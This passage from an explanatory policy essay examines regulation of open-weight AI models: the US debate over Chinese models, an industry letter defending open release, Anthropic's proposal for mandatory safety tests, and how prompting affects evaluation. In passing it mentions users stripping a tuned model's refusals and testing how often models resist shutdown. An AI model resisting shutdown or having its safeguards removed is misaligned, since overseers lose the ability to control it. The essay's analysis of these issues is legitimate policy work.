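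Neither approach settles who should be responsible for harm when a stranger has modified the weights, and Tse and colleagues leave the question open. They expect much of the practical work to be done by hosting sites, which can still check who downloads a model and remove dangerous versions.

### The American debate over Chinese models

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It advised the government to collect evidence on their marginal risks and be ready to act if those risks grew. Its report treated open-weight models as a single category, regardless of their origin.

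By July 2026, the argument was largely about China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the change to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, which it suspected of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) without permission. Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

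Such a ban would hinder research at American companies without stopping criminals from downloading the models. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the main publishers of base models, and OpenAI did not publish one for gpt-oss. Researchers at American companies would still have Olmo 3 and Trinity Large, but they would lose many of the pairs of base and tuned models that studies of tuning depend on.

Sanctions for distillation may apply to a developer's tuned weights but not its base weights, because developers typically train on another model's answers late in the process. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. If that is accurate, a rule against distilled models might cover R1 but not its base model. But outsiders can't check the statement, and the Stanford report scores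 DeepSeek 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data. Ordinary web pages also contain plenty of text that people copied from chatbots.

The United States has shown that it can restrict hosted models quickly. In June 2026 it issued an export-control order against two of Anthropic's models. The Next Web describes the order as the first such measure aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. It depended on users' nationality, and Anthropic had no practical way to apply that restriction on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. A government could also stop companies from hosting published weights and sites from distributing them, but copies already on private disks would still work.

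### The case for wide release

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter opposing restrictions on open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and PPC Land counted 77 organisations within days. The letter compares open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, when developers published code that others could study and improve. Such code now supports most of the internet and systems that the US military relies on.

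The comparison with free software works well for the benefits. Nobody in 1985 could have listed everything that people would build on free software, and requiring people to justify each use in advance would have prevented much of it. The comparison is weaker for the risks, because programmers can read source code to see what it does and repair the faults they find, but nobody can read a model's weights that way.

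A better argument for release concerns who holds power over the technology. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without strong open models, the skill to train and run AI could be concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. Under the order of June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models at once because of a dispute between the company and a government. A hospital or a foreign ministry that depends on AI might reasonably want a system that nobody else can switch off.

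Defenders of wide release also expect it to make people safer. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it to old or unusual software, and use it on data they could never send to another company. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself. Outsiders also need the base model to check claims about the effects of tuning.

### Anthropic's case for testing

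Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which it could do whether or not it published the weights. A ban on use by American businesses would not help with cyberattacks or biological attacks either, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

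Amodei instead proposes tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The statement disagrees most sharply with the letter about defence. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as the example. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. This argument is persuasive for biology. It is weaker for software, where defenders can write a fix within days of learning about a flaw, although getting everyone to install it takes longer. The letter may therefore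 be right about many uses of open models but wrong about biological weapons, the use that could kill the most people.

Critics question Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it strange that an industry sued for training on pirated books complains about distillation. It also objects that worrying about the wrong state having AI capabilities is not really an argument about safety.

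Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones faced delays, but that doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea. The exemption for less capable models also answers part of the objection. The main difficulty is applying one rule to both open and closed models. If testers examine each model as people will get it, a hosted model can pass with the help of filters and account checks that an open one can't have. If they examine only the weights, without refusals, a hosted model could fail for abilities that its customers can't reach. Tse and colleagues would test hosted models the first way and open weights the second. This is defensible because the dangers differ, but a rule with the same wording for everyone would then be stricter for open models in practice. Sacks's objection will come up again whenever someone has to set the pass mark.

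Amodei would use the tests to decide whether open models pose a greater risk. He also mentions research on training models in separable parts as a way to make open weights safer. If that research succeeds, an open model could pass even the stricter kind of test.

### Where prompting would change the rules

A rule that allows developers to publish tuned weights but not base weights would achieve little, because users can remove a tuned model's refusals, and it would greatly hinder researchers. Smaller changes would be more useful, though this rule would be the most direct response to the evidence on prompting.

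Approval should apply to a particular set of weights, not to everything released under a model's name. A separate approval for the base model would usually be a formality, unless the developer suppressed the model's hazardous knowledge after pretraining. A policy like DeepSeek's could therefore require the developer to check, before releasing a base model, whether the tuned model's rating depends on later training having removed an ability. If it does, the base model needs a full assessment.

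Testers who measure what a model tends to do would have to report which prompt they used. For a tuned model, they can reasonably report one figure, such as how often it resists being shut down, under the default settings. A base model has no single default, since the same figure could be low after three demonstrations of a careful assistant and high after three of a reckless one. A developer could report results for a bare question, for a prompt it recommends and for a prompt written to elicit the worst behavior. A business would learn more from the spread between these results than from any one of them.

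Tests that already involve fine-tuning would change least, because adding demonstrations to the prompt will seldom reveal much more about a model that has been retrained to be as dangerous as possible. Prompts are still worth trying first, because they need few resources and quickly reveal abilities the model has without fine-tuning.

European law would need a rule for companies that change a model's character without changing its weights. A more sensible rule than treating every long prompt as a modification would put the duty on whoever offers the prompted model to the public, and base it on how the product behaves. If every long prompt counted as a modification, millions of people would become providers of AI models. Under the more sensible rule, a shop that builds a customer assistant from a base model would be responsible for the assistant, and the developer would be responsible for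 having described accurately what the weights can do.

Documentation is the easiest thing to change. Chinese guidance already asks developers to warn people who download a model, and DeepSeek plans to publish a statement about its risk assessment with each release. For a base model, the warning should say that the model has had no safety fine-tuning and that any refusals depend heavily on the prompt. The developer could also include a short prompt it has tested, with the results of attacks on that prompt, and say whether the pretraining text contained instruction data. This would help a small company that chose the base version because it was listed first, but it would not hinder an attacker.
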